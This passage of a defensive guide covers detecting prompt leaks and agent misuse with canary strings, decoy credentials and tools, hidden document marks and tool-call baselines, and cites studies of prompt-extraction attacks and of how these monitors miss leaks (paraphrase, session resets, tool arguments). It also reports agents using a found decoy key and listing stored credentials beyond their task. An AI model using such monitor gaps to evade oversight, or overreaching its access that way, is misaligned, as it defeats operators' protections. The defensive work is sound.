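The example token in *Canary Token Injection* has eight characters. If these are hexadecimal, there are 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, possible tokens. That sounds like plenty, but with *n* live tokens of length *L*, the expected number of pairs that happen to be identical is

*n*(*n* − 1) / (2 · 16ᴸ)

A million live tokens form about 500 billion pairs. With 4.3 billion possible token values, the expected number of identical pairs is about 116. When two customers share a token, a reply that repeats one customer's own token can look like a leak from the other. With 32 characters, or 128 bits, the expected number of identical pairs falls to about 10⁻²⁷.

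The gateway could avoid duplicates by checking each new token against the registry, but short tokens would still match unrelated text. Suppose 1,000 of the shop's replies each hour contain a random eight-character reference, such as a parcel number. Each reference has a one in 4,295 chance of matching one of the million live tokens, so the gateway would raise a false alarm about every four hours.

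Vigil's default of 16 characters already makes both problems negligible. With 32, the gateway can also accept partial matches, which helps when a model drops or miscopies a few characters. If any 12 consecutive characters count as a match, a random 12-character string would match any of a million 32-character tokens about once in 13 million attempts.

### Matching in streamed and altered text

Most assistants send a reply in small pieces as the model writes it, and a canary can start in one piece and finish in the next. A gateway that searches each piece separately will miss it. For a 32-character canary, the gateway should keep the last 31 characters it has received and put them in front of the next piece before searching.

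A gateway that only has to raise an alarm can send each piece immediately, but one that has to block the canary must hold back those 31 characters until the next piece arrives. Text before the canary can still leak. If a 2,000-word system prompt has a single canary halfway through, the first 1,000 words may already have been sent by the time the search finds it. Spreading several canaries through the prompt reduces the leak. Withholding the whole reply until the search finishes prevents it, but makes every customer wait.

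Text can also change form before it is sent, so the gateway should normalise both the canary and the outgoing text by converting them to one case, removing spaces, punctuation and invisible characters, and replacing lookalike characters with standard ones. It can also decode common encodings and search the result. It should count the 31 characters after normalisation, since the original text may be much longer. Removing spaces also joins unrelated numbers, which is another reason to avoid short tokens.

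Normalisation handles careless copying and simple disguises. It doesn't help when the model summarises or paraphrases the protected text, because the canary is usually missing from the result.

### Rotation, logs and tests

The operator should replace canaries regularly, since people who have seen one can remove it from whatever they copy. Replacement also helps to date a leak, because a string used only in March must have come from text that the system handled in March. This works only if the registry keeps retired strings. *Canary Token Injection* includes an alarm for very old tokens, whose appearance may mean that a provider's model has memorised them, but by default it deletes its records after 30 days, which is usually less time than it takes to train and release a model. An operator can delete the customer's identity on schedule and still keep the string, its date and its placement.

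Putting a fresh canary at the very start of every prompt can make requests slower and more expensive, because providers often cache their processing of a prompt's unchanged opening. A canary that changes only with each version of the system prompt avoids this, but it can't show which session leaked.

The most common false alarms probably come from the operator's own staff and software. A gateway that logs full prompts also logs the canaries. If an engineer pastes a log entry into the assistant, or the company adds old transcripts to the assistant's searchable documents, a canary will appear in a reply without any attack. The log should therefore store an identifier for the canary instead of the string. *Canary Token Injection* also lists shared accounts and automated tests that reuse customer IDs as likely causes. Tests therefore need their own IDs and registry.

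Canaries can also appear in reports based on logs. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted canary strings in synthetic conversations, grouped 3,000 of the conversations by topic and produced a short summary of each group. When the summaries quoted example conversations, canaries appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted instances (2.8%) leaked, but one quoted example was enough to expose a group.

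Mehta then withheld summaries of groups with fewer than 25 conversations and removed text that looked like personal data, after which no canaries appeared. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the removal rules included patterns for the canaries. A customer's description of an unusual illness would match none of those patterns and could still appear in a summary. Operators should search a report for canaries before stripping them out, because stripping them removes the evidence of a leak.

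A canary check can also fail without any visible sign. In version 0.3.1 of grith, the command that adds a canary stores it only in its own memory and then exits, so the monitor that inspects traffic never receives it. Unless the operator edits the configuration file, a leak of that canary can't trigger an alarm. grith clearly warns users about this, but other products may have similar undocumented faults, so the operator's known-answer probes should include a reply containing a live test canary.

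### How much a hit proves

grith's manual says that a canary in an outbound call "is proof that something is exfiltrating", whereas other signals are only estimates of risk. With a long random string this is nearly right. Only 36% of our gateway's ordinary blocks are correct, but a 128-bit string never turns up by chance, however much traffic there is. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, found no false positives when they searched 1,000 labelled pieces of text from AI agents for planted markers.

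A hit proves only that the canary string has moved, not who moved it or why. The cause may be an engineer working with a log file. Symantec's article similarly warns that an employee who opens a honeytoken may be a thief or just confused, and that the company needs other evidence to tell which.

The stronger objection to canaries is that they can miss leaks. Leaked text may omit the string, change it beyond recognition or leave through a channel that nobody searches. An operator who hasn't measured how often this happens can't tell whether an absence of detections means that the system is secure or that the canary doesn't work.

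### The Vigil and Rebuff comparison

Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested how often a canary appears when a system prompt leaks. They built a document assistant on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and collected 11,000 prompts that reliably made it disclose its instructions, 1,000 for each of 11 classes of attack. They added 1,000 harmless prompts and ran them all through the open-source scanners LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff.

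Vigil and Rebuff put a canary string in front of the system prompt and check for it in the reply. In the comparison, LLM Guard used only a trained classifier for incoming prompts.

| Canary check | Leaks detected, by class of attack |
|---|---|
| Vigil, default | 0% |
| Vigil, canary moved inside the system prompt | 0% |
| Rebuff, default | 0–1% |
| Rebuff, with added instructions about the canary | 41–94% |

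The assistant disclosed its instructions but left out the canary. Gakh and Bahsi think the model didn't regard the string as part of the instructions the attacker had asked for. Both products also surround the canary with symbols. Vigil's look like code comment markers, and a model may skip comments.

They then added a line to Rebuff's system prompt that called the canary a secret and told the model to include it only if someone asked for its instructions. This version detected 72% of leaks on average, which is a large improvement. But because the model is now told to output the canary on request, a hit may show only that someone asked for the system prompt, not that the rest of it leaked.

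The amended check also seems to have caused false alarms. Gakh and Bahsi give no separate figure for it, but Rebuff overall flagged 34 of the 1,000 harmless prompts. Its other three scanners can account for at most 28 of those, so the canary check must have flagged at least six. At our gateway, which handles 10,000 requests an hour, the same rate would produce about 60 false alarms an hour. A hit from this version would be far from proof, even though the string is random, because the model can include it in a reply to a harmless question.

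The other scanners did far better than the default canaries. LLM Guard detected 99.9% of the attacks but also flagged 12.7% of the harmless prompts. Vigil detected 83.8% of the attacks with no false positives, and its canary contributed nothing to that result.

These results cover one old model and two products that their developers appear to have abandoned. Only about 2% of the attack prompts worked on GPT-4o and 19% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Gakh and Bahsi didn't test the canaries on those models. A current model might be better or worse at copying the string exactly. Disguising the canary as ordinary text, such as a policy reference number in the middle of a sentence, might help, but this needs testing too.

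A simple alternative for system prompts is to search replies for passages of the prompt itself. Gakh and Bahsi note that this takes more computing than searching for one short string but still works when the model leaves out the canary. Like any search of the output, it fails if the model alters the text enough.

### Looking inside the model and across the conversation

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) combines canaries with two other monitors to detect the theft of credentials, such as passwords and access keys, from a model's prompt.

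Their honeytokens are false credentials that sit beside the real ones in the prompt. A simple statistical model learns which characters tend to follow each other in real credentials of each type and generates new ones to match, so that an attacker can't pick out the fakes by their appearance. If there are *m* real credentials and *k* honeytokens, an attacker takes one at random, and the search misses a fraction *β* of leaked honeytokens, then

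probability of an alarm = *k* / (*m* + *k*) · (1 − *β*)

With one real key, three honeytokens and a 1% miss rate, the probability is about 74%. It falls to nearly zero if the attacker can tell which key the assistant's tools use.

The second monitor looks at the model's internal numbers before it writes a reply. At each layer it monitors, it averages them over the last positions in the prompt and measures how far they are from those of 500 harmless prompts:

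distance = √( Σ (*z*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ)² / (*σ*ᵢ² + 0.001) )

Here *z*ᵢ is one of the model's internal numbers, *μ*ᵢ is its average on harmless prompts and *σ*ᵢ² is its variance. A small neural network turns the distances from the last quarter of the layers into an alarm. The monitor reads the end of the prompt because these models process text in order, so the numbers computed at the credential can't reflect a malicious request that comes later.

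The third monitor keeps a running leakage score to catch attackers who extract a secret a little at a time. After each reply, a trained model uses that reply to try to pick the real secret out from 16 false alternatives. The score rises by about zero if the reply gives no clue, and by log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, if it gives the secret away completely. The system blocks the reply when the total reaches a budget, which was 10 bits in the main test. At that budget the monitor needs at least three turns to block anything, so Chauhan and Revankar rely on the other two monitors to catch a sudden leak.

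In their tests on single messages, the canary search alone performed poorly:

| Monitor | Attacks detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Canary search | 30% | 0% |
| Canary search and input filter | 82% | 15% |
| Activation monitor | 88% | 1.5% |
| Combined system without the activation monitor | 71% | 0.8% |
| Full combined system | 94% | 1.8% |

The canary search detects an attack only if a honeytoken appears in the reply, so some of its misses may be attacks that failed. In a separate small test where honeytokens did leak, the search caught every case.

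To test detection of slow leaks, Chauhan and Revankar wrote 50 conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight attempts to extract part of a secret. The running score detected 45 of the conversations (90%), typically at about the ninth turn, while honeytokens detected 6% and a classifier that judged each turn separately detected 12%. With only 50 synthetic conversations, the score's result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 78% to 97%. The score also missed conversations that ended early, and an attacker could reset it by starting a new session. All the conversations contained attacks, so the reported absence of false blocks is weak evidence of how often the score would block ordinary customers.

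Like Sandoval and Topcu's method, the activation monitor can't be used with most hosted models. For an assistant with tools, a more serious limitation is that the tests exclude credentials in structured tool arguments. Chauhan and Revankar call this a severe blind spot, because many agents use credentials mainly in tool calls. El Yagoubi and colleagues sampled 100 scenarios for each of five models and found that agents passed sensitive data to outside tools in 62–86% of them. A canary search can cover tool calls if the gateway checks the complete arguments before each call goes out.

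### What silence is worth

If the operator knows how often a leak triggers the canary alarm, silence does put a limit on leaks. Let *q* be the share of sessions in which protected text leaks, and let the sensitivity *s* be the share of those leaks that trigger the alarm. If sessions are independent, the probability of no alarm in *n* sessions is

(1 − *q·s*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*n·q·s*)

This falls to 5% when *n·q·s* is about 3. After *n* silent sessions, the operator can therefore be 95% confident that

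*q* ≤ 3 / (*n·s*)

Here is what 100,000 silent sessions would mean for different sensitivities:

| Sensitivity | Where the figure comes from | Highest plausible leak rate | Leaks in 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | Rebuff with added instructions, average | 1 in 24,000 | 4 |
| 40% | Illustration | 1 in 13,000 | 7 or 8 |
| 8% | Marker search by El Yagoubi and colleagues | 1 in 2,700 | 38 |
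| 0% | Vigil | No limit | No limit |

The last column is 3/*s*, so it doesn't depend on the number of sessions. At 40% sensitivity, seven leaks could have gone unnoticed in a week without a detection, and the same is true of a year. Seven leaks are a lower rate when there are more sessions, but only a more sensitive canary reduces the number that could have been missed.

El Yagoubi and colleagues planted three kinds of secret: unique markers, realistic false identifiers such as card numbers, and facts in ordinary language. The marker search found only 8% of the leaks, mostly because the others contained no marker. The 8% is a share of all leaks, not of leaked markers. But an operator who relies on markers alone will miss a fact in ordinary language, such as a customer's medical history, whenever the model rephrases it.

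In the same study, 41.7% of 4,979 test runs had a clean final reply but leaked data in messages between agents or in shared memory. These made up about 60% of all runs with any leak. A canary search that covers only final replies would miss every one of them. However, El Yagoubi and colleagues count any unneeded private data in an internal message as a leak, which is stricter than many operators would be.

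Only sessions marked with a canary should count toward the number of sessions tested. *Canary Token Injection* suggests marking only 10% of requests in production. If the shop marked 10% of its sessions, only 10,000 of its 100,000 sessions would count, and at 40% sensitivity the limit would rise from one leak in 13,000 sessions to one in 1,300.

To measure the sensitivity, the operator can stage leaks on a test copy of the assistant and count how many trigger the alarm. If 40 of 100 do, the true sensitivity could be as low as 30%. A cautious operator would use that lower figure, which gives a limit of one in 10,000. *ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a useful control, which is to insert the canary in a random half of the test runs and try to tell from the output which runs contain it. The runs without a canary show how often the method raises a false alarm. In the paper's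 tests, random hexadecimal strings generally worked better as canaries than rare words or false statements such as "The sun rises from the west".

Choi and colleagues wrote their queries to draw out the canary, so their results describe the worst case. An attacker who wants the shop's supplier prices will ask for the prices, and the canary may never appear. The queries used to stage leaks should request the information a real attacker would want. They also need updating as attacks change, because a canary that appears in 40% of today's staged leaks may appear in none of the leaks from a new technique.

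## Decoy credentials, documents and tools

A decoy outside the prompt raises an alarm when somebody opens or uses it. Unlike a canary string, it doesn't depend on a search of outgoing text, so it can reveal a leak that bypassed the gateway. If an intruder copies a false cloud key from a programmer's laptop, nothing passes through the gateway, but the cloud provider records any attempt to log in with the key. However, the alarm may come weeks after the theft, because the thief has to use the key first.

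### Four decoys and their alarms

| Decoy | What sets it off | Who receives the alarm | What the alarm proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| False cloud key | A login attempt | The operator, through the cloud provider's log | Somebody has the key and tried it |
| Document that calls home | Software opens the file and contacts a hidden address | Whoever registered the address | Something opened the file |
| False record in a search index | A search returns the record, or someone writes to a contact address in it | The operator, from the search log or the mailbox | The record came up in a search, or its text reached someone who acted on it |
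| False tool or server | An agent connects to it or calls it | The decoy service or the gateway | Something read the entry and acted on it |

The decoy key is a working key to an empty account. Many operators get theirs from Canarytokens, a free service run by the security company Thinkst. Thinkst monitors the accounts and sends the alerts. Zeltser's *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* puts the delay between a login attempt and the alert at 2 to 30 minutes.

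A decoy document that contacts a server when opened reveals the time and usually the network address of whoever opened it. It fails if the reader is offline, and it works poorly for catching AI tools, which often extract the text and discard the part that contacts the server.

The false record needs the most care because many search indexes return the closest matches to a question, so an employee's honest question about suppliers could bring up an invented one. The operator can get a stronger signal than a search match alone by giving the invented supplier an email address that nobody else uses. A message to that address means that somebody saw the record and believed it, although the operator still needs the search log to find out how it reached them.

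One kind of decoy is a false server entry in the file that lists the outside tools an agent can use. Thinkst (2026) generates such entries for MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and aims them at an "overly-curious agent". Zeltser marks the entry as disabled so that the operator's own agent leaves it alone. An alarm then points to an intruder who has read the file. If an agent connects to every listed server at startup, the alarm should go off only when something calls a tool.

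The operator can also add a decoy tool to the list that the model receives. If the model calls it, the call passes through the gateway, which raises the alarm. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a detector of this kind that has passed 20 unit tests, but the paper's benchmark comparison leaves it out. There is therefore no evidence yet of how often a model calls the decoy in an ordinary session.

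### The Grafana Labs intrusion

In April 2025 a decoy exposed an intruder at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. An employee had changed an automated job on GitHub, where the company keeps its code, and the change let outsiders run commands with access to company credentials. The attacker hid a command in the name of a code branch. Andersson and Moore, in *Lessons from that security incident when everything went wrong*, a talk by two of the company's staff, give the times:

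| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 April, 17:52 | The faulty change takes effect |
| 26 April, 04:30 | The attacker starts copying credentials |
| 06:15 | The attacker tests them, and a decoy raises the alarm |
| 08:00 | The security team opens an incident |
| 11:00 | The team understands how far the intrusion went |

(The transcript also gives 16:15 for the alarm, which must be a slip, since the response had begun by then.)

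The attacker had run TruffleHog, a program that finds credentials and checks whether they work, and one of the credentials it found was a fake AWS key. According to the talk, the alarm came an hour and three-quarters after the theft began, and the team took another hour and three-quarters to open an incident. These times seem inconsistent with Grafana Labs' blog post on its canary tokens (2025), which says that the company contained the intrusion "within minutes".

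The decoy didn't prevent the theft. According to Grafana Labs' *Grafana security update* (2025), the attacker used a stolen credential to repeat the attack on four private repositories. The company's post-incident review found that some credentials and a repository of tools had been exposed. It also found that no code had changed and that the attacker had not reached production systems or customer data.

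Moore says the company got "a tiny bit lucky" because the attacker decided to test the credentials. Grafana Labs was using the paid version of Thinkst's service. TruffleHog recognises keys from the free version and doesn't test them, so a free decoy would not have raised an alert. Grafana Labs' first statement also cites a report by the security firm Mandiant, which puts the average time between stealing a credential and exploiting it at 11 days. If the attacker had waited that long, the decoy would not have raised an alert until then.

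The company's next serious breach suggests that decoys can also miss attackers who already hold a working credential and only want to copy code, since they have little reason to try any others. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says that the company detected malicious activity in May 2026 and replaced many credentials, but missed one. Attackers began copying its repositories on 14 May, and the security team learned of this about 43 hours later, through a ransom demand. The review's timeline mentions no decoy alarm, although the company had said in 2025 that it had planted tens of thousands of decoys.

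### Hidden marks in documents

None of these decoys helps much when an employee pastes a confidential contract into a public chatbot. In *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) hide a 128-bit identifier in the text itself. A filter at the AI service, or at a company proxy that handles AI traffic, checks for the identifier before the text reaches the model.

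They hide it in four ways. The first replaces ordinary spaces with others that look the same, the second adds invisible characters, and the third swaps Latin letters for identical-looking Cyrillic ones. In the fourth, a small language model writes an entire false document in which the choice of words encodes the identifier. Here is how often each mark survived in 100 documents:

| Processing | Altered spaces | Invisible characters | Lookalike letters | Word choice |
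|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and paste, new line breaks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Standardising or collapsing spaces | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Removing invisible formatting | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Replacing lookalike letters | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Removing all non-ASCII characters | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Removing punctuation and capitals | 100% | 100% | 8% | 0% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

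In these results, altered spaces and invisible characters don't always survive routine clean-up on their own, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that all the methods do. Using several marks together helps if they fail in different ways. The combination of invisible characters, lookalike letters and word choice survived 97% of the time when an attacker deliberately stripped out hidden characters. Adding altered spaces reduced this to zero, because the stripping deleted those spaces and garbled the text that the decoder needed.

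A gateway that normalises text before searching for canary strings would destroy some of these marks, so it has to look for them first. By my calculation from the encoding rules, altered spaces and lookalike letters carry the identifier in roughly the first 70 words, so an employee who pastes only the third paragraph would not copy the mark. Raz and colleagues suggest that repeating the mark might help, but they tested whole documents.

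As one would expect with 128-bit identifiers, the decoders found no false matches in 800 attempts on unmarked text.

Raz and colleagues also tested the marks against ransomware that uses a language model to plan its attack. Without the filter, the ransomware encrypted its targets and finished in about three minutes. In two runs with the filter, the proxy stopped the ransomware when it first submitted a marked document for analysis, after 63 and 113 seconds, and no files were encrypted.

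This shows that the parts work together, but not how often they would catch a real attacker. The researchers routed all of the program's AI traffic through their own proxy. Real malware would contact an AI provider directly, so the provider would have to run the filter and tell the document's owner, and the paper does not specify how. Malware with a local model would avoid the filter. For now, the method is more useful to a company that wants to catch uploads by its own staff.

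### What makes a decoy believable

Two of the 288 files were marked, and the ransomware chose ten. A random choice of ten would have included a marked file only about 7% of the time, but the ransomware chose by filename, and one marked file was named "Crypto_Wallet_Seed_Phrase.txt".

*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) applies decoys to passwords. A website stores several false passwords, or honeywords, alongside each user's real one. A thief who steals and cracks the file can't tell which is real, and a login with a false one triggers an alarm. A separate server, the honeychecker, records which password is real, so stealing the password file doesn't reveal it. eWeek's *Polluting Password Files Can Make Attacks Detectable* reports a detection chance above 95% with 20 honeywords per password. The calculation is the same as in Chauhan and Revankar's formula for false credentials in a prompt,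 since 20 of the 21 choices are false.

The calculation requires flatness, which means that a thief can't do better than a random guess at which password is real. If the real password is "liverpool1987" and the rest are random characters, adding more honeywords is useless. If a thief can pick out the real password half the time, the chance of an alarm is 50%, however many honeywords there are. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) reports that no major login platform has adopted honeywords after more than a decade, and lists flatness among the unsolved problems.

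Weinberg (2026), in *PHANTOM*, tries to measure believability directly. The system generates false credentials that use a company's own domain, service names and naming habits, and gives each one a score:

*B* = 0.2 · format + 0.3 · fit with the company + 0.2 · statistical normality + 0.3 · human acceptance

Each part is scored from 0 to 1. Statistical normality measures whether the values have a realistic mix of random and readable text. PHANTOM's decoys averaged 0.778, compared with 0.576 for decoys made from generic templates. Nearly all the template decoys had the right format, but they fitted the company poorly.

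Using a company's own naming habits is sensible, but the score is weak evidence that the decoys would fool anyone. No people took part in the test, and "human acceptance" comes from a rule that mostly rewards fit with the company, which PHANTOM was built to supply. The paper's reported acceptance rates, 100% for PHANTOM and 6.2% for templates, are the shares of decoys with an overall score of at least 0.65. If these rates were the human part of the formula, the average scores would be about 0.83 and 0.43, which differ from the published averages. The scanners were also simulated, and the test included only 32 decoys of each kind.

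An operator would learn more by testing flatness directly. They could give colleagues or an AI agent a mix of false credentials and revoked real ones, and ask them to pick out the real ones. Testing with an agent matters because attackers can tell their own agents what to look for. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attack agent that correctly identified open-source honeypots, which are entire decoy systems, in 97% of cases when its prompt included clues and 19% when it didn't.

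Even a convincing decoy does nothing if the intruder has no reason to touch it. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, built a mock records service with a debugging page that leaked a real key. In two sessions with decoys nearby, a small model found the leak and exported the records in six requests without touching a decoy. Ghifiardi then compared three versions of the page, using another small model:

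| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent exported records | Sessions in which the gateway cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks a real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Returns a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All of the prevention came from closing the leak, and the decoy added detection. The instructions told the agent where to look, so the 19 alarms don't measure how often an intruder would find the decoy without help.

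### Who else touches a decoy

Decoys now cause more false alarms than they used to, which weakens the usual argument that they cause almost none because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch them. When Grafana Labs first planted its decoys, several employees set them off while looking around. The company also advises against putting many in public repositories, where automated scanners search for exposed keys. Zeltser finds that decoy web links cause the most false alarms, because people click on them and indexing software fetches every link it finds.

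Agents are a new source of false alarms. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its prompt but fetched the debugging page, used the "leaked" key it found there instead, and lost its access. In a later test with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the decoy and didn't use it. Two agents are too few to establish a rate, but the first agent's behavior contradicts the assumption behind decoys that no legitimate user would use them.

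*AI Coding Agents Found Triggering Endpoint Security Rules Built to Catch Attackers* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a week of data from the security company Sophos, in which coding agents on ordinary office computers decrypted browser passwords and listed stored credentials during routine work. An agent that lists every stored credential may well come across a decoy. However, Sophos calls its findings an early read, and they concern detection rules rather than decoys.

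Suppose programmers run 1,000 agent sessions a day, and one session in 10,000 uses a decoy by mistake. That makes about three false alarms a month. If a real intruder sets off a decoy once a year, fewer than 3% of the alarms are real, which is far worse than the 36% of our gateway's ordinary blocks that are correct. Decoys are still worth having because three alarms a month are few enough to investigate individually, but an alarm shouldn't automatically shut down large parts of the company.

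### Where to put decoys

- Put them where an intruder has to look. A leak that the operator has just closed is an excellent place.
- Use each decoy in only one place, so that the alarm identifies the place. Grafana Labs adds others at company level to catch a breach of any repository.
- Choose a name that blends in. Grafana Labs suggests `AWS_API_CREDS` rather than `CANARY_TOKEN_AWS`.
- Keep the list of decoys on a separate system, as the honeychecker does, and out of reach of the company's own agents.
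- Set off each new decoy once to check that the alert reaches somebody who is awake.

Telling staff about the decoys reduces false alarms but may also warn a dishonest employee. A reasonable compromise is to announce that decoys exist without saying where they are. Decoys will still leave gaps in coverage. *Honeypots for AI Agents* points out that an agent reading its credentials from an unusual location will never encounter a decoy in the standard one.

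### The first response

When a decoy key is stolen, the operator needs to revoke the real credentials stored beside it, since whoever took the decoy probably took those too. Revoking the decoy itself achieves nothing because it never had any permissions. Grafana Labs' 2026 breach shows how much damage a single missed credential can do.

A narrow, temporary block is safer while it is unclear whether the alarm is real. Ghifiardi's gateway blocks only the client that used the decoy, for 15 minutes. In a test on Google's cloud, it refused the attacker's requests within about 0.3 seconds of a login attempt on a decoy server, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

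The next step is to find out who triggered the alert. The list of decoys shows where the key was, and the alert may include a network address, though a VPN can disguise it. If it was an employee, asking why they opened the file is often enough to resolve the alert. If it was an agent, its owner can check the transcript to see whether the agent was exploring on its own or following an instruction hidden in something it had read.

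Before cleaning anything up, the operator should copy the relevant logs to a place the intruder can't reach. The attacker in 2025 deleted the copied code and the records of the jobs that had run it, but Grafana Labs could still reconstruct the attack from its own copy of the GitHub logs. The operator should keep the triggered decoy on the list after replacing it, because the thief may sell the old key and the next person to try it will set off the alarm again.

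## Unusual tool calls

A decoy raises an alarm only if someone interacts with it, but an attacker who controls an agent may need just the agent's real tools. For example, the function that emails a customer about a refund can also email a customer list to a stranger. To tell these uses apart, an operator can compare each tool call with what the agent normally does on that kind of task.

### What to record

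The record of a tool call should include the tool, its arguments, the result and the verdict, and identify the agent, the task and the user. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, would add the chain of people and agents that passed on the authority to make the call, the limits of that authority, and the source of the text that prompted the call. The source matters because a request to change a supplier's bank details is routine in a manager's message but alarming in an email the agent has just opened.

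The operator should also store a fingerprint of each tool's description. *TraceAegis* (2025) explains that tools following the MCP standard come with a name, a description and an input schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts. Models use these to choose and call tools, so an agent's behavior can change when a vendor rewrites a description, even if the operator has changed nothing.

Suppose our shop runs a second agent, which reads suppliers' invoices, matches them to purchase orders and queues payments. These are the features to compare, with invented values:

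| Feature | Unusual for the invoice agent | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per session | 60 calls instead of about six | An invoice with 50 lines |
| New tools | First call to the customer database | A release added a feature |
| New destinations | An email domain or bank account it has never used | A new supplier |
| Argument size and type | 40,000 characters in a notes field that usually holds 200 | A pasted error message |
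| Schema failures | Repeated calls with missing or invented arguments | The tool's format has changed |
| Denied calls and retries | Five versions of one denied payment in a minute | An expired permission |
| Data volume | 3,000 supplier records instead of three | The annual audit |
| Private read, then outbound send | Bank details, then an external email | A query to that supplier |

Each agent and task needs its own baseline of normal tool calls. The support agent emails customers all day, while the invoice agent hardly ever emails anyone outside the company. If they shared a baseline, an external email from the invoice agent would look ordinary.

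### Fixed rules

The simplest detector is a rule that somebody writes in advance. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) sorts such rules by what a monitor has to know. With examples from our shop, the four kinds are:

- *The current call.* Refuse any refund above $300.
- *Earlier calls.* Pay only an account number that the agent has read from the supplier database in this session.
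- *Earlier calls and their timing.* An approval covers a payment for ten minutes.
- *The meaning of free text.* Never send medical details to an outsider.

Software can enforce the first three exactly, provided that it receives every call. The fourth needs a guardrail classifier, which makes mistakes.

A rule that uses earlier calls can stop harm that builds up in small amounts. Ray gives the example of a daily cap for each recipient. Before a transfer of amount *v* to recipient *k* on day *w*, the gateway checks that

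spent(*k*, *w*) + *v* ≤ cap

and adds *v* to the total if it allows the transfer. With a cap of $500, the gateway would block the third refund of $200 to the same person, although each refund is below the single-call limit. The total belongs to the recipient and the day, so starting a new session doesn't reset it.

Such rules are also hard to bypass with false claims, which don't affect whether a number exceeds a cap. By contrast, when Ray added a short false claim of prior approval to 35 harmful instructions, eight of 11 judge models missed 20 to 60 percentage points more of them.

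But a rule catches only what its author anticipated, and broad rules block too much legitimate work. For example, a ban on sending outbound messages after reading any private data would stop the support agent from telling a customer where her parcel is.

### Baselines for each agent

A baseline lets the gateway flag behavior that no rule covers. The operator collects a few weeks of sessions for one agent and one task, and finds the value of each feature that only one session in 1,000 exceeds. The gateway flags later sessions that exceed any of these values. This works better than a limit based on the average and standard deviation, because a few very long sessions can distort both. Estimating a one-in-1,000 limit with any confidence takes several thousand sessions, so a new agent has to start with fixed rules or a similar agent's baseline.

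Eight features with such limits could flag up to 0.8% of normal sessions, or 480 alerts a day at 60,000 sessions a day. This is the same multiple-testing problem that affects sliced block rates.

The baseline for tools and destinations is a list of those the agent has already used. A new entry is not very informative if the agent researches suppliers on the web, because it visits new sites constantly. It is more informative if the agent pays the same 40 suppliers every month, because it should rarely need to send money to a new bank account.

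Changes to the model, its instructions or its tools can make a baseline out of date. The operator should build a new baseline after each release and check what changed before accepting the new baseline as normal.

### Transition models

Counting calls ignores their order. A transition model records how often each step follows another, and scores a new step by how rare it is:

surprise = −log₂(probability of this step, given the previous one)

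Each extra bit of surprise means that the step is half as likely. Suppose the log contains 10,000 steps that followed "read invoice":

| Next step | Count | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match purchase order | 9,700 | 97% | 0.04 bits |
| Ask a colleague | 290 | 2.9% | 5.1 bits |
| Send external email | 10 | 0.1% | 10.0 bits |

The external email stands out clearly. Its score is based on only ten past examples, but this adds little uncertainty, since the true probability is probably between 0.05% and 0.18%, or 9 to 11 bits. A step that has never occurred would have infinite surprise, so the usual practice is to add one to every count. With 20 possible next steps, an unseen one then scores about 13 bits.

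Total surprise grows with the length of a session, so the operator should not compare totals without correcting for length. In this example the average step has 0.2 bits of surprise, so 50 ordinary steps total about 10 bits, as much as the single external email. The operator can use the highest step score in the session instead, or subtract the expected surprise from each step's score before adding them up.

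The operator also has to decide which actions count as the same step. Reading invoice 481 and reading invoice 482, for example, should share a label. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) sorts all activity into four types: roughly, looking at something new, checking recent work, planning, and everything else. Its classifier uses some context, so a retry right after an error counts as a check. But four types are too few for security, because saving a file and calling an outside service can both fall under "everything else". Labels that included the class of destination, such as internal, known supplier or unknown, would separate them, but every added label leaves fewer examples of each transition.

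A high score doesn't mean that a step is harmful, since all ten past emails may have been queries about a wrong tax number. Harmful steps can also score low. If a forged invoice contains a thief's bank account, the agent may read, match and pay it in the usual order, and only the new destination account would look unusual.

### The SafetyDrift experiment

If the operator has labels showing which past sessions ended badly, a transition model can estimate the chance that the current one will. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes such a model. After each step, the model updates three facts: the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and how reversible its actions are. Twelve rules turn these facts into one of five levels (safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated). A session reaches "violated" when the agent has read sensitive data,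 used the network and done something irreversible.

Dhodapkar and Pishori then counted the moves between levels. From "mild", a session stayed there on the next step 74% of the time, rose to "elevated" 13% of the time and went straight to "violated" 13% of the time. From "elevated", it went to "violated" 7% of the time. The chance of a violation within two steps of "mild" is therefore

0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 24%

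Within five steps it is 46%. The monitor raises an alarm when this probability passes a threshold, and it has a separate set of transition probabilities for each of four kinds of task. (The paper also concludes that every agent left unsupervised will eventually commit a violation. That follows from a model in which no task ever finishes, whereas the real runs averaged about eight steps.)

The data came from 357 runs of 40 simulated office and programming tasks, with Claude Sonnet as the agent. These are the results on the 72 runs that the researchers kept for testing:

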